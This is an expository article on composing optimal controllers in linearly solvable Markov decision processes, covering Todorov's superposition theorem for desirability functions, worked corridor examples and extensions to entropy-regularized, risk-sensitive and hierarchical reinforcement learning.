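# Combining optimal controllers: when solutions to separate goals add up to a solution for the combined goal

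## Control costs, desirability and the linear Bellman equation

Optimal control studies how to steer a system over time at the lowest total cost. The system may be a rocket, a robot arm or a network router, and the controller is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system can be in. Finding the best rule usually takes a lot of computation, and changing the goal usually means starting again. Composition avoids this by building the best controller for a combined goal directly from the best controllers for the separate goals, with no new planning. In general this fails or works only roughly. It works exactly in one family of problems, where the cost includes a penalty for every departure from the way the system would move on its own, and the combined controller is a weighted sum of the existing ones.

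A combined goal can mean achieving either of two goals (either-goal composition, or OR) or both together (both-goals composition, or AND). For example, a person is choosing among three cafés, each scored out of ten for coffee and for quiet. Café A scores 10 for coffee and 0 for quiet, café B scores 0 and 10, and café C scores 7 and 7. The person already has a plan for good coffee (go to A) and a plan for quiet (go to B). If either one will do, the person only has to decide which of those two cafés is nearer. If the person wants both and adds up the scores, the best choice is C, with 14 points against 10 for each of the others, and neither existing plan leads there. In much harder problems too, OR combinations can be exact, while AND combinations usually are not, because the best compromise may lie somewhere that no component solution goes.

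### The ordinary Bellman equation

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states x, actions u, a cost ℓ(x,u) for taking action u in state x, and transition probabilities p(x'|x,u) for the next state x'. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rocket, where the state is position, velocity and remaining fuel, the action is the thrust, and a good policy reaches the target without wasting fuel.

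Picking the cheapest action at each moment does not work, since a cheap step now can make everything afterwards expensive. Looking through all possible futures does not work either, because their number grows exponentially with time. The usual remedy is the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost of starting in x and acting optimally from there on. As Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, explains, it compresses everything relevant about the future into one number per state. The cost-to-go satisfies the Bellman equation:

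v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x,u) + E[v(x')] }

The best one can do from x is to find the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go of wherever the system lands. In a first-exit problem the process stops on reaching any of a set of boundary states, and there v(x) equals a final cost f(x). (Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience, mostly counts rewards instead of costs. The minimum then becomes a maximum and the cost-to-go becomes a "value function". The mathematics is the same with the signs flipped.)

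The minimum is the only operation in the equation that prevents solutions from adding. For a fixed policy, the expected cost for the sum of two cost functions is the sum of the two expected costs. But when we minimize over policies, the lowest expected cost for the sum is at least the sum of the two lowest expected costs, and they are equal only when a single policy is best for both. In the café example, which uses rewards instead of costs, adding the two best scores gives 20, a score that no café has. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, and Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, both identify this minimum (or maximum) as the nonlinear operation that makes the equation hard to solve.

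Randomness can cause errors in the OR case too. Suppose the only bus from home stops at random at either A or B. The trip is worth 5 on average to someone who wants coffee and 5 on average to someone who wants quiet, but it is always worth 10 to someone who would accept either. Taking the larger of the two stored averages gives only 5. So even for OR, the old solutions suffice only when the problem has some structure.

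### Paying to change the odds

Todorov proposed the linearly solvable MDP, or LMDP. An action label such as "go left" matters only through the transition probabilities it stands for, so an LMDP drops the labels and lets the controller choose the next-state distribution u(x'|x) directly.

With no further rules every problem would be trivial, because the controller could send the system straight to the goal. Hence the passive dynamics p(x'|x), which describe how the system moves with no control applied, typically a random walk. The controller may not give any probability to a transition that is impossible under p. For the transitions that remain, it pays according to how far it bends the odds:

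ℓ(x,u) = q(x) + KL(u(·|x) || p(·|x)), where KL(u||p) = Σ u(x'|x) log[u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)]

The state cost q(x) is arbitrary and measures how undesirable state x is. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when u equals p and positive otherwise. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), interprets it as the controller's expected payment. Before each step, the controller offers to pay log(u/p) for each possible next state, an amount that is negative for states it makes less likely than under p. After the step, it pays the amount it offered for the state that occurred.

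Todorov's smallest example is a coin toss in which heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time avoids the state cost but incurs a KL cost of log 2, about 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The optimum is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of about 0.38. Optimal controllers in this framework are generally random, because making an outcome certain incurs a high KL cost.

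### Deriving the optimal controller

The derivation, which Todorov gives in full in the supplement to the 2009 paper, is short. Putting the LMDP cost into the Bellman equation gives

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of E_u[ log(u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)) + v(x') ]

where E_u is the average over next states drawn from u. Now define the desirability function z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x') = −log z(x'), the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

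E_u[ log( u(x'|x) / (p(x'|x) z(x')) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between u and the product pz, but pz does not sum to one, so it is not a probability distribution. The sum it does have is the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics:

G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

Dividing pz by G[z](x) makes it a proper distribution, and the division leaves behind a term −log G[z](x). The expression to minimize is therefore

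−log G[z](x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G[z](x) )

Only the KL divergence depends on u, and its lowest possible value, zero, occurs exactly when its two arguments are equal. So nobody has to search over actions. The optimal law is

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x)

The controller takes the passive odds and tilts them towards desirable states, in proportion to their desirability. What remains of the Bellman equation is v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x), and exponentiating both sides gives

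exp(q(x)) z(x) = G[z](x)

with z(x) = exp(−f(x)) on the boundary. G[z] is a weighted average of z, so the equation is linear in z. The minimum has gone, and no approximation has come in along the way.

For example, suppose a corridor has two cells, with cell 1 next to a left exit and cell 2 next to a right exit. From either cell, the passive dynamics step left or right with probability 1/2 each. Each step has cost q = log 1.5, about 0.41. Leaving by the left exit has zero cost, so z = 1 there, and leaving by the right exit has infinite cost, so z = 0 there. The linear equation is 1.5 z₁ = (1 + z₂)/2 for cell 1 and 1.5 z₂ = z₁/2 for cell 2, with the solution z₁ = 3/8 and z₂ = 1/8. From cell 1, the optimal controller therefore steps left with probability 1/(1 + 1/8) = 8/9. It sometimes steps right because preventing this entirely would cost more than it saves. From cell 2, it always steps left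 because stepping right has infinite cost.

For a problem of any size the same calculation is one system of linear equations. Write N for the interior states, T for the boundary states, and P for the matrix of passive transition probabilities:

(diag(exp(q_N)) − P_NN) z_N = P_NT exp(−f)

Todorov compares the computation with that of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it until nothing changes. Each evaluation solves a linear system of the same kind, so solving the LMDP takes about half the computation of one iteration. The running cost and the passive dynamics are on the left of the equation, and the final cost f appears only on the right, in exponentiated form. This separation matters more for composition than the saving in computation, because Todorov's 2009 superposition theorem depends on it. Esterhuysen and Jonsson use the same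 arrangement to compute a matrix with one column per terminal state. Multiplying this matrix by the exponentiated terminal rewards gives the desirability of every interior state, for any choice of terminal rewards.

There is also a way to read z without solving anything. Replacing z(x') on the right-hand side by its own equation, over and over, gives the formula that Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, calls the path-integral representation:

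z(x) = E_p[ exp(−total state cost along the path) ]

The total includes the final cost, and the average is taken over paths of the uncontrolled system. In the corridor, a path that leaves cell 1 at once by the left exit contributes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A path that first goes to cell 2 and back contributes 1/27, and so on, and the contributions add up to 3/8. A state is therefore desirable if the uncontrolled system has a decent chance of ending well from there. Several moderately good routes can make a state more desirable than one good route would. Todorov describes this as a built-in preference for error tolerance. Where every available step lies on a good path, the controller can leave the passive dynamics unchanged and incur no control cost.

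### How special the framework is

In continuous time, the same construction applies to a control-affine diffusion, dx = a(x)dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω), where ω is Brownian noise and the control cost is |u|²/(2σ²) per unit time. This cost is the KL divergence between the controlled and passive motions, which requires the noise to enter through the same channels B(x) as the control. Kappen (2005) developed the continuous form in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, and Todorov (2006, 2009) developed the discrete one. Dvijotham and Todorov report that the two lines of work began independently and built on earlier results by Fleming and Mitter.

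Kappen's paper also illustrates OR under noise with a particle that drifts towards a wall and may pass through either of two narrow slits. While the wall is far off, noise will probably carry the particle near one of the slits, so the optimal controller steers towards the midpoint between them and commits to one only late. A controller that picked the nearer slit at the outset and stuck to it would waste effort, so following one of the two single-slit policies throughout is not optimal for the goal "either slit".

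The restrictions limit which problems fit the framework, though less than they may seem to. Todorov regards the KL control cost as a sensible measure of effort and not much of a limitation. A more serious restriction is that noise and control must be able to cause the same transitions, which rules out disturbances that push the system in directions the controller cannot. Control cost is also tied to noise, so it is high where there is little noise. The linearity also depends on how costs are added up over time. The equation is linear for first-exit problems and problems with a fixed end time, and it becomes an eigenvalue problem for long-run average cost. With discounting, where later costs count for less by a factor α per step, it becomes exp(q)z = G[z^α], which is not linear. This is a drawback because discounting is the default in most of reinforcement learning.

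For problems that come with a fixed list of actions, Todorov builds an LMDP, choosing p and q so that each original action, seen as a distribution over next states, has the same cost as before. One solves the LMDP and then replaces each optimal distribution with the nearest original action, since the original controller cannot do everything the LMDP controller can. On a machine-repair problem with 100 states and 50 time steps, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the true optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. That is encouraging, but the problem is small and Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error.

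### Agents that choose actions

Most learning agents choose only an action, such as a motor command or a move in a game, and the environment determines what follows. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning keeps the KL penalty but applies it to the choice of action. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses a reference policy π₀(a|s), the agent's default way of picking action a in state s, and a temperature τ that scales the penalty for departing from it. The agent chooses its policy π to maximize the expected discounted sum of r − τ KL(π||π₀), where r is the reward at each step.

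The central object is the soft Q-function Q(s,a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, later KL charges included. It leaves out the charge for the present step, which does not depend on which action came up. Given Q, the agent has to maximize E_π[Q(s,a)] − τ KL(π||π₀) in each state. This is the LMDP minimization with the sign reversed, and completing the KL divergence solves it in the same way. The best achievable value is

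V(s) = τ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

and the policy that attains it is the Boltzmann policy,

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

The formula for V is a log-sum-exp, a smoothed version of the maximum. It never exceeds the largest Q-value of the available actions, and it falls short of it by at most τ log(1/π₀(a|s)), where a is the best action. With four actions, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, that is at most 1.39. (Some authors leave out the weights π₀. The smoothed maximum then lies above the true one, by at most log n for n actions at temperature 1, as *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) records.)

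At high temperature τ, the agent stays close to the reference policy whatever the rewards. As τ goes to zero, the problem becomes ordinary optimal control, as *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) notes, and the smoothed maximum becomes an ordinary maximum. If the reference policy is uniform, the KL penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus for random behaviour, hence the name "entropy-regularized".

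So far the match with the LMDP is complete: π₀ stands in for the passive dynamics, exp(Q/τ) for desirability, and the Boltzmann policy for u*. The match can break at the next step back in time, where Q comes from the values of the states that follow:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γV(s') ]

Here γ is the discount factor. Set γ = 1 and suppose that each action leads to one certain next state. Then the average disappears, and substituting Q into the formula for V gives

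exp(V(s)/τ) = Σ π₀(a|s) exp(r/τ) exp(V(s')/τ)

This is the linear Bellman equation again, with exp(V/τ) as the desirability. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) derives it in this form for a known deterministic system.

If the next state is random, the average over outcomes ends up inside the exponential, and the exponential of an average is generally not the average of the exponentials. Suppose some action leads with equal probability to a state with desirability 1 (cost-to-go 0) or to one with desirability 0.01 (cost-to-go about 4.6), with no other reward or cost and τ = 1. An ordinary agent that takes the action cannot change these odds, so its expected cost is 2.3. An LMDP controller with the same odds as its passive dynamics would shift them to about 99 to 1 in favor of the better state, at a control cost of 0.64. Its total expected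 cost, including the small chance of the worse state, is 0.68.

Esterhuysen and Jonsson include this requirement in their definition of an LMDP. For every reweighting of the default next-state probabilities, there must be a policy over actions that produces it. Deterministic environments satisfy the requirement because choosing an action in them is the same as choosing a next state. Blumenthal and colleagues make a related point about whole trajectories. The ideal distribution weights each path by its exponentiated reward, but there may be no policy that produces it, because that would require changing the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. This is why exact composition results in deep reinforcement learning tend to assume deterministic dynamics.

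## Adding desirability functions: Todorov's 2009 theorem

In the linear Bellman equation, a new final cost f changes only the boundary values z = exp(−f). *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) uses this to prove that a weighted sum of old desirability functions solves a new task exactly, and that the old controllers also combine to give the new task's controller.

### The theorem and its proof

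Take K component tasks with the same passive dynamics p, the same state cost q, and the same interior and boundary states. Only their final costs f₁, …, f_K differ. Someone has already solved each task and stored its desirability function z_k. The composite task has a final cost f that satisfies, for some weights w_k and at every boundary state,

f(x) = −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k(x))

Then the desirability function of the composite task, at every state, is

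z(x) = Σ w_k z_k(x)

To prove this, start at the boundary. There z = exp(−f) and z_k = exp(−f_k), so the condition on f already says that z is the weighted sum. In the interior, each component satisfies exp(q)z_k = G[z_k]. Multiply each of these equations by w_k and add them up. Since G takes an average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the result is

exp(q) Σ w_k z_k = G[ Σ w_k z_k ]

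The weighted sum therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the composite task and has the right boundary values. It is the only such solution if the uncontrolled system eventually reaches the boundary and q is never negative. The difference d between two solutions with the same boundary values would satisfy d = Md, where M = diag(exp(−q_N))P_NN, and hence d = Mⁿd for every n. Under these conditions Mⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so d is zero.

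The formula for f is a smoothed minimum. With all weights equal to 1, f is at most the lowest f_k and no more than log K below it. If each exit has a finite cost in only one component, f with these weights equals that cost. A terminal state has a low final cost in the composite task if it has one in at least one component, so this is an either-goal composition. Adding the final costs would instead multiply the boundary desirabilities. The product of the component solutions generally does not solve the linear equation in the interior, so the theorem does not cover tasks that require both goals.

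Giving component k a weight w_k is equivalent to subtracting log w_k from its final cost, since w_k exp(−f_k) = exp(−(f_k − log w_k)). A weight of 1/2 therefore adds log 2, about 0.69, to the final cost, and a weight of 2 subtracts the same amount. Multiplying all the weights by the same number shifts the cost-to-go equally everywhere, so it does not affect the controller.

### Mixing the controllers

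Putting the weighted sum into the optimal law u* = pz/G[z] gives

u*(x'|x) = Σ w_k p(x'|x) z_k(x') / Σ w_s G[z_s](x)

Each term on top contains p(x'|x)z_k(x'), which is G[z_k](x) times the optimal law u*_k of component k. The composite law is therefore a mixture of the component laws, in which component k has weight w_k G[z_k](x)/Σ w_s G[z_s](x). Finally, G[z_k] = exp(q)z_k, and the factor exp(q(x)) is the same for every component, so it cancels:

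u*(·|x) = Σ m_k(x) u*_k(·|x), with m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_s z_s(x)

If every w_k is positive, the mixture weights m_k(x) are positive and sum to one. One can therefore run the composite controller by drawing a component at random with probability m_k(x), letting it take one step, and drawing again at the next state with the new weights. The fixed weight w_k measures how well the goal of component k fits the present task, and z_k(x) measures how easily the system can reach that goal from x. A component's mixture weight shrinks toward zero as its goal becomes much harder to reach than the others.

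In continuous time, the optimal control is u*(x) = σ²B(x)ᵀ∇z(x)/z(x). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the same steps give u*(x) = Σ m_k(x)u*_k(x), with the same weights. Todorov calls this agreement surprising, because the discrete controller mixes probability distributions while the continuous one averages forces. For example, if two equally weighted components push equally hard in opposite directions, the continuous controller does not push. The two rules agree because, over a short time h, a control shifts the average outcome by an amount proportional to h, while noise spreads the outcomes by a much larger amount, proportional to √h. Choosing one of the two pushes at random, with equal probability, then has almost the same effect as applying their average.

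### A corridor with two exits

A corridor has positions 0 to 4, with exits at 0 and 4. Under the passive dynamics, the agent steps left or right with probability 1/2 each, and there is no state cost. In the task "exit left only", the left exit has zero cost and the right exit has infinite cost. The desirability of each position is then the probability that a random walk starting there leaves on the left: z_L = (1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0). The task "exit right only" has the mirror image, z_R = (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1).

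Suppose either exit is now acceptable, but the right one has a cost of ln 2. The weights are 1 and 1/2, and the weighted sum is z = (1, 7/8, 3/4, 5/8, 1/2). In the middle, the mixture weights are (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 for the left-exit controller and (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 for the right-exit controller. The left-exit controller steps left from there with probability 3/4 and the right-exit controller with probability 1/4, so the composite steps left with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, or 0.583. The direct formula p(1|2)z(1)/G[z](2) gives the same result, (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/4) = 7/12.

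| Position | Weight of left-exit controller | Its probability of stepping left | Same for right-exit controller | Same for composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

From the middle, the composite controller has an expected cost of −ln(3/4), or 0.288. Under it, the walk exits on the left with probability 2/3, which equals the left-exit controller's mixture weight there. Always using the left-exit controller would cost 0.693, and always using the right-exit controller would cost 1.386. Leaving the walk uncontrolled would cost 0.347, because it incurs a cost of ln 2 half the time.

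The weights have to change with position. Keeping the middle weights of 2/3 and 1/3 everywhere gives an expected cost of 0.426, which is worse than using no control. Most of the extra cost comes from position 3, where the fixed blend steps left with probability 0.78 instead of 0.6 and incurs a KL cost of 0.163 per visit instead of 0.020.

The tasks must also share their exits, even when their goals differ. Suppose the "exit left" task were solved in a corridor with a wall at position 4 instead of an exit. The walk would eventually leave on the left without any control, so z would be 1 everywhere. Combining that solution with its mirror image, using the same weights as before, gives z = 3/2 in the middle instead of 3/4. A z above 1 means a negative cost-to-go, which is impossible in a task with no negative costs. Each component task must therefore also end at the exits that belong to other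 goals, with an infinite or at least high cost there.

### From quadratic costs to costs of any shape

The theorem is most useful where the component solutions have explicit formulas. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. For a fixed end time T, the cost-to-go stays quadratic throughout:

v_k(x,t) = ½xᵀV_k(t)x + α_k(t)

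Integrating two differential equations backwards from T gives V_k and α_k, and the optimal control is a linear function of the state. Each desirability function is then a Gaussian. A sum of these Gaussians solves a task whose final cost is minus the logarithm of a Gaussian mixture, and with enough Gaussians, costs of this form can approximate any final cost arbitrarily closely. The final cost therefore need not be quadratic, although the dynamics must still be linear and the running cost quadratic.

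Todorov demonstrates this with a point moving on a line, dx = u dt + 0.2 dω, over ten units of time, with no state cost and final costs of the form d(x − c)²/2. A single target gives the usual linear controller. Three targets with different d give a cost-to-go with several valleys and a strongly nonlinear controller. Seven equally sharp targets, spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, give a cost-to-go with one flat-bottomed valley. The controller then pushes the state into the flat region and applies little control once the state is inside.

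Engineers rarely compute the constants α_k for LQG controllers because they have no effect on the separate controllers. They do affect the mixture weights, so anyone reusing existing controllers in a mixture needs them. In this system α_k = ½ log(1 + 0.04 d(T − t)). In the three-target example, d is 15 for the sharpest target and 0.1 for the loosest, so at the start α_k is 0.97 and 0.02 respectively. Leaving the constants out would overweight the sharpest target relative to the loosest by a factor of 2.6.

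The same formulas explain the late choice in Kappen's two-slit problem. In Todorov's system, a target with d = 5 has a bump of variance 0.2 + 0.04τ when τ units of time remain. If two equal bumps are centered at −0.7 and 0.7, their sum has a single peak at 0 as long as their standard deviation exceeds 0.7, which holds while τ is above 7.25. During that time the optimal control steers towards the midpoint. Then the peak splits in two, and the control steers towards one target or the other.

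### Which solutions to store

The matrix of Esterhuysen and Jonsson has one component per boundary state, which is enough for any final cost, but a large problem may have thousands of boundary states. Todorov looked for a smaller set by approximating such a matrix:

H = (diag(exp(q_N)) − P_NN)⁻¹ P_NT

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes H as a sum of simple terms in decreasing order of size. Each term pairs a pattern of boundary values with the interior solution it produces. The first R terms give the best least-squares approximation to H possible with R components. If future tasks belong to a known family, one can tune the components to it by applying the SVD to H multiplied by the boundary values of sample tasks from that family.

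The test problem is a disk with a drift, an L-shaped obstacle and a small constant cost for time spent inside. Each task specifies a direction in which the system should leave the disk. The final cost is zero in that direction and rises to almost 13 on the opposite side. Todorov divided the disk into 24,520 interior and 4,163 boundary states and computed components from 200 sample directions. He then compared approximations using 70 and 40 components with the exact solution for one direction. Both reproduced z well. The cost-to-go v = −log z was harder to approximate, and its approximation was undefined near parts of the boundary because the approximate z was negative there.

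Negative values can arise because SVD components, unlike true desirability functions, take both signs. The theorem doesn't require the components to solve any control problem, as long as their weighted sum is positive on the boundary. But a truncated SVD matches the boundary values only approximately. On the far side of the disk the true value is about exp(−13), or two millionths, so a tiny error can change its sign. An error of that size has a negligible effect on the least-squares fit, but the controller depends on the ratios between neighbouring values of z, and a negative value would mean a negative probability. In preliminary work, Todorov used a version of the SVD restricted to positive components, which were also more localized.

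The trouble stays near the boundary because fine detail in the final cost fades with distance from it. Todorov's *Primitives for optimal control* makes this explicit in an earlier version of the theory, for problems with a fixed end time and no state cost. The components in that version are eigenfunctions of the passive dynamics, which keep their shape under the uncontrolled motion and change only in size. Each one's contribution shrinks exponentially as the time remaining increases, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A new task changes only their sizes at the end time. A learner can estimate the eigenfunctions from recordings of the uncontrolled system, without a model and before anyone has set a task.

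Other researchers had used a similar basis, called proto-value functions, to approximate the value function. Todorov suggests using them to approximate its exponential instead, because the exponential obeys a linear equation.

### Arms, divers and gymnasts

Todorov also built a model of human reaching, with a two-jointed arm moving in a horizontal plane. Its state has two joint angles, two joint velocities, and a counter for how long the hand has been moving slowly. The counter makes reaching a first-exit problem by ending the movement once the hand has been slow for long enough. Without it, the task would end whenever the speed reached zero, including at the start. The grid has about 20 million states, but noise can move the arm to only about 50 neighbouring states in one step of 0.02 seconds, so solving the linear equation took less than two minutes.

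A single controller produced movements of different lengths and durations, with realistic-looking speed profiles. Todorov then mixed the controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could switch targets midway if it was knocked off course. The targets were far apart and the final costs were steep, so one component dominated almost everywhere. With closer targets or gentler costs, the mixture would aim between them. Todorov describes these results as preliminary, and they come only from simulation.

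In the same year, da Silva, Durand and Popović published the same superposition rule for continuous problems of fixed duration in *Linear Bellman Combination for Control of Character Animation* (2009). They wanted to let animators reuse controllers that had taken a lot of work to make. Given a new final cost f, their method finds the weights w_k by projecting exp(−f) onto the functions exp(−f_k), which requires solving only a small linear system. If two component goals are close together, the sum of their functions exp(−f_k) has a peak between them, and the character aims for an intermediate goal. If they are far apart, the sum has two peaks, and the character pursues one goal or the other. Negative weights, or weights that do not sum to roughly one, are a sign that the components suit the new goal badly.

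One test combined a dive that rotates too little with one that rotates too far, to obtain a vertical entry into the water. The state-dependent mixture achieved this, but a plain average with the same fixed weights failed. In another test, da Silva and colleagues combined three controllers, each built for a different initial rate of rotation, and compared the result with a single controller at eight starting rates. The mixture had a lower cost at all eight. They also combined a walking controller tuned for flat ground with one tuned for slopes. The combined controller climbed a ten-degree slope, where the flat-ground controller stayed upright but made no progress.

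These characters have too many joints for a grid, so da Silva and colleagues approximated each cost-to-go by a quadratic function around one example movement. The component controllers were then not exactly optimal, and the theorem did not strictly apply. The method can still tolerate some error. If every stored cost-to-go is within δ of the truth, every z_k is correct to within a factor of exp(δ), and so is any sum of them with positive weights. The cost-to-go computed for the composite task is then also within δ of the truth. This argument needs positive components and weights, so it does not cover the truncated SVD, where large terms of opposite sign can cancel. It is also of little use for states far from every example movement, where the quadratic approximations may be badly wrong.

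### Where linearity ends

Everything the theorem requires the problems to share is part of the linear equation, so the proof fails if any of it differs. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), which builds hierarchies from blends of solved tasks, also requires the tasks to have identical states, transitions and internal rewards.

Suppose the state costs q_k differ. The sum Σ w_k z_k is still positive and has the intended boundary values, so it solves some LMDP exactly. Solving the Bellman equation backwards for the state cost of that LMDP gives

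q(x) = log Σ m_k(x) exp(q_k(x))

This is seldom the cost anyone wanted. If one task has a penalty of 2 for standing on a carpet and another has none, the combined controller behaves as if the penalty were 1.43 where the two mixture weights are equal, and close to 2 where the first task's weight is much larger. Da Silva and colleagues needed a running penalty to keep their characters from straying into odd poses. All the components had to have the same penalty, so the team centered it on an average movement.

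Fixed-duration problems also need a shared end time, because the equation links z at each moment to z at the next. Da Silva and colleagues list this requirement as one of their two main limitations, since steps and jumps of different lengths take different times. First-exit problems don't have this requirement, because the process ends whenever it reaches the boundary.

Adding desirabilities fails under discounting by a factor α, because they enter the equation as z^α and the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. For example, suppose a state x always leads to a state y, from which the passive dynamics reach goal A or goal B with probability 1/2 each, and only control has a cost. If either goal is acceptable, no control is needed, so the desirability of x is 1. If only A is acceptable, forcing that outcome at y has a cost of log 2, which is discounted to α log 2 at x. The desirability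 of x is then 2^(−α), or 0.536 for α = 0.9, and the same holds for B. The sum is 1.07 instead of 1, which again implies a negative cost. With ten steps before y instead of one, the sum is 1.57. If all weights are 1, the sum is never less than the true desirability, so the composite task never looks harder than it is. Where delay matters, a constant state cost per step penalizes it and keeps the equation linear. Todorov used one in both the disk and the arm model.

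For long-run average cost, the eigenvalue equation is exp(−c)z = diag(exp(−q))Pz, where c is the average cost. The process never ends, so there is no boundary on which two tasks could differ, and tasks with the same dynamics and state cost are the same task. If their state costs differ, each z is an eigenvector of a different matrix, and the sum is generally an eigenvector of neither. The weights in the sum are also arbitrary, because an eigenvector has no fixed scale.

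### Risk and optimism

The KL cost is one member of a larger family. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replaced the expected cost with (1/α) log E[exp(α × cost)], which for small α is roughly the expected cost plus a multiple of α times the variance. (This α is a measure of risk aversion and has nothing to do with discounting.) Positive α makes the controller risk-averse and negative α makes it risk-seeking. If one also replaces the KL divergence with a related measure, the Rényi divergence of order α, the Bellman equation becomes linear in z = exp((α − 1)v). As α goes to zero, the ordinary LMDP returns. For tasks that share α, the dynamics and the running cost, a weighted sum of z-functions solves the task with final cost

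f = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ w_k exp((α − 1)f_k)

For α below 1, this is a smoothed minimum, as in Todorov's theorem, and it becomes less sharp as α approaches 1. Above 1 it is a smoothed maximum, so a terminal state has a low cost in the composite only if its cost is low in every component.

At α = 1, the equation is linear in the cost-to-go, v(x) = q(x) + E_p[v(x')]. Adding the final and running costs of two problems therefore adds their costs-to-go, which gives an exact composition for pursuing both goals. A game that Dvijotham and Todorov prove equivalent to the risk-averse problem explains why. The controller proposes a distribution over next states, and an adversary then chooses the actual distribution, with a KL penalty for departing from the proposal. At α = 1, the adversary's best reply exactly cancels the controller's changes, so the system follows its passive dynamics. The cost-to-go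 is then the expected cost under those dynamics, which is additive because it involves no minimization.

The resulting controller, proportional to p exp(−v), can still be useful outside the game. One round of policy iteration on the ordinary LMDP, starting from the uncontrolled system, gives the same controller. In the five-position corridor with exit costs of 0 and 1, it steps left from the middle with probability 0.622, while the LMDP optimum is 0.616. But if the right exit has infinite cost, v is infinite at every interior position, because a random walk from any of them may end there, and the method gives no guidance. For α above 1, the adversary has more influence than the controller and the system drifts towards higher costs, so only an extremely cautious controller can use the smoothed maximum.

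*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent generalization that restores the ordinary actions LMDPs drop. The agent incurs a KL penalty with weight 1/λ_P for departing from a reference policy. It may also plan with transition probabilities that differ from the real ones, at a KL penalty with weight 1/λ_S. When λ_P = λ_S = λ > 0, the Bellman equation is linear in exp(−λv). Desirabilities then add for tasks that differ only in final cost, and policies mix with state-dependent weights, as in Todorov's theorem. When λ_P and λ_S differ, the equation contains an expected desirability raised to the power λ_P/λ_S, and superposition fails in the same way as under discounting.

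This extends exact composition to agents that choose actions in a random environment, but the objective is optimistic. With λ = 1, Bhole and colleagues' agent assigns a cost of 0.68 to the earlier gamble between desirabilities 1 and 0.01, as an LMDP controller would, although the actual expected cost is 2.3. It would therefore choose the gamble over a guaranteed cost of 1. In a deterministic environment, the optimistic and ordinary problems are the same because each action has only one possible outcome.

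## Hierarchies built from a basis of solved tasks

Superposition lets an agent reuse a library of solved tasks, but each solution contains one number per state, which is too many in a large problem. Hierarchical reinforcement learning handles large problems by splitting them into subtasks. A taxi driver, for example, plans a sequence of pick-ups and drop-offs and works out the route for each one separately. In most such methods, a top-level policy selects one subtask at a time, which runs until it finishes. In an LMDP, several subtasks can guide the same step, because their desirability functions add.

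### A library in two matrices

A robot that has learned to reach each of ten rooms would normally have to learn another 45 policies, one for each pair, to reach the nearer of any two rooms. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2017) avoid this extra learning in *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs* by using a module they first described in the preprint *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*.

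The module, called a multitask LMDP, has two matrices. Q_b has a row for each boundary state and a column for each solved task, which holds the task's boundary desirabilities exp(−f). Z_i, the desirability basis matrix, has a row for each interior state, and its columns hold the matching solutions. A new task is a column q_b of boundary desirabilities (unrelated to the state cost q(x)). If some weights w satisfy q_b = Q_b w, the solution is

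z_i = Z_i w

This is Todorov's superposition theorem in matrix form, so the solution is exact, and the optimal controller follows from it without planning.

Saxe and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-jointed arm whose state consists of the shoulder and elbow angles. The new task is to put the hand anywhere inside a rectangle, but each task in the library is to reach a single pair of joint angles. Since any point in the rectangle will do, this is an either-goal composition. A weighted sum of the library's solutions moves the hand into the rectangle without any training on rectangles, and the same library can express tasks where the target is a cross or a circle.

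A fixed library cannot reproduce every q_b. When there is no exact fit, Saxe and colleagues choose w to minimize ‖q_b − Q_b w‖ while keeping every entry of Q_b w non-negative, since no cost corresponds to a negative desirability. The resulting controller is still optimal, but for a task with boundary values Q_b w, not the requested ones. As with Todorov's truncated SVD, an error too small to affect the least-squares fit can badly distort a high cost, so the fit is least reliable at the exits the agent should avoid. At an exit with a cost of 7, for example, an error of 0.009 in the desirability lowers the apparent cost to 4.6.

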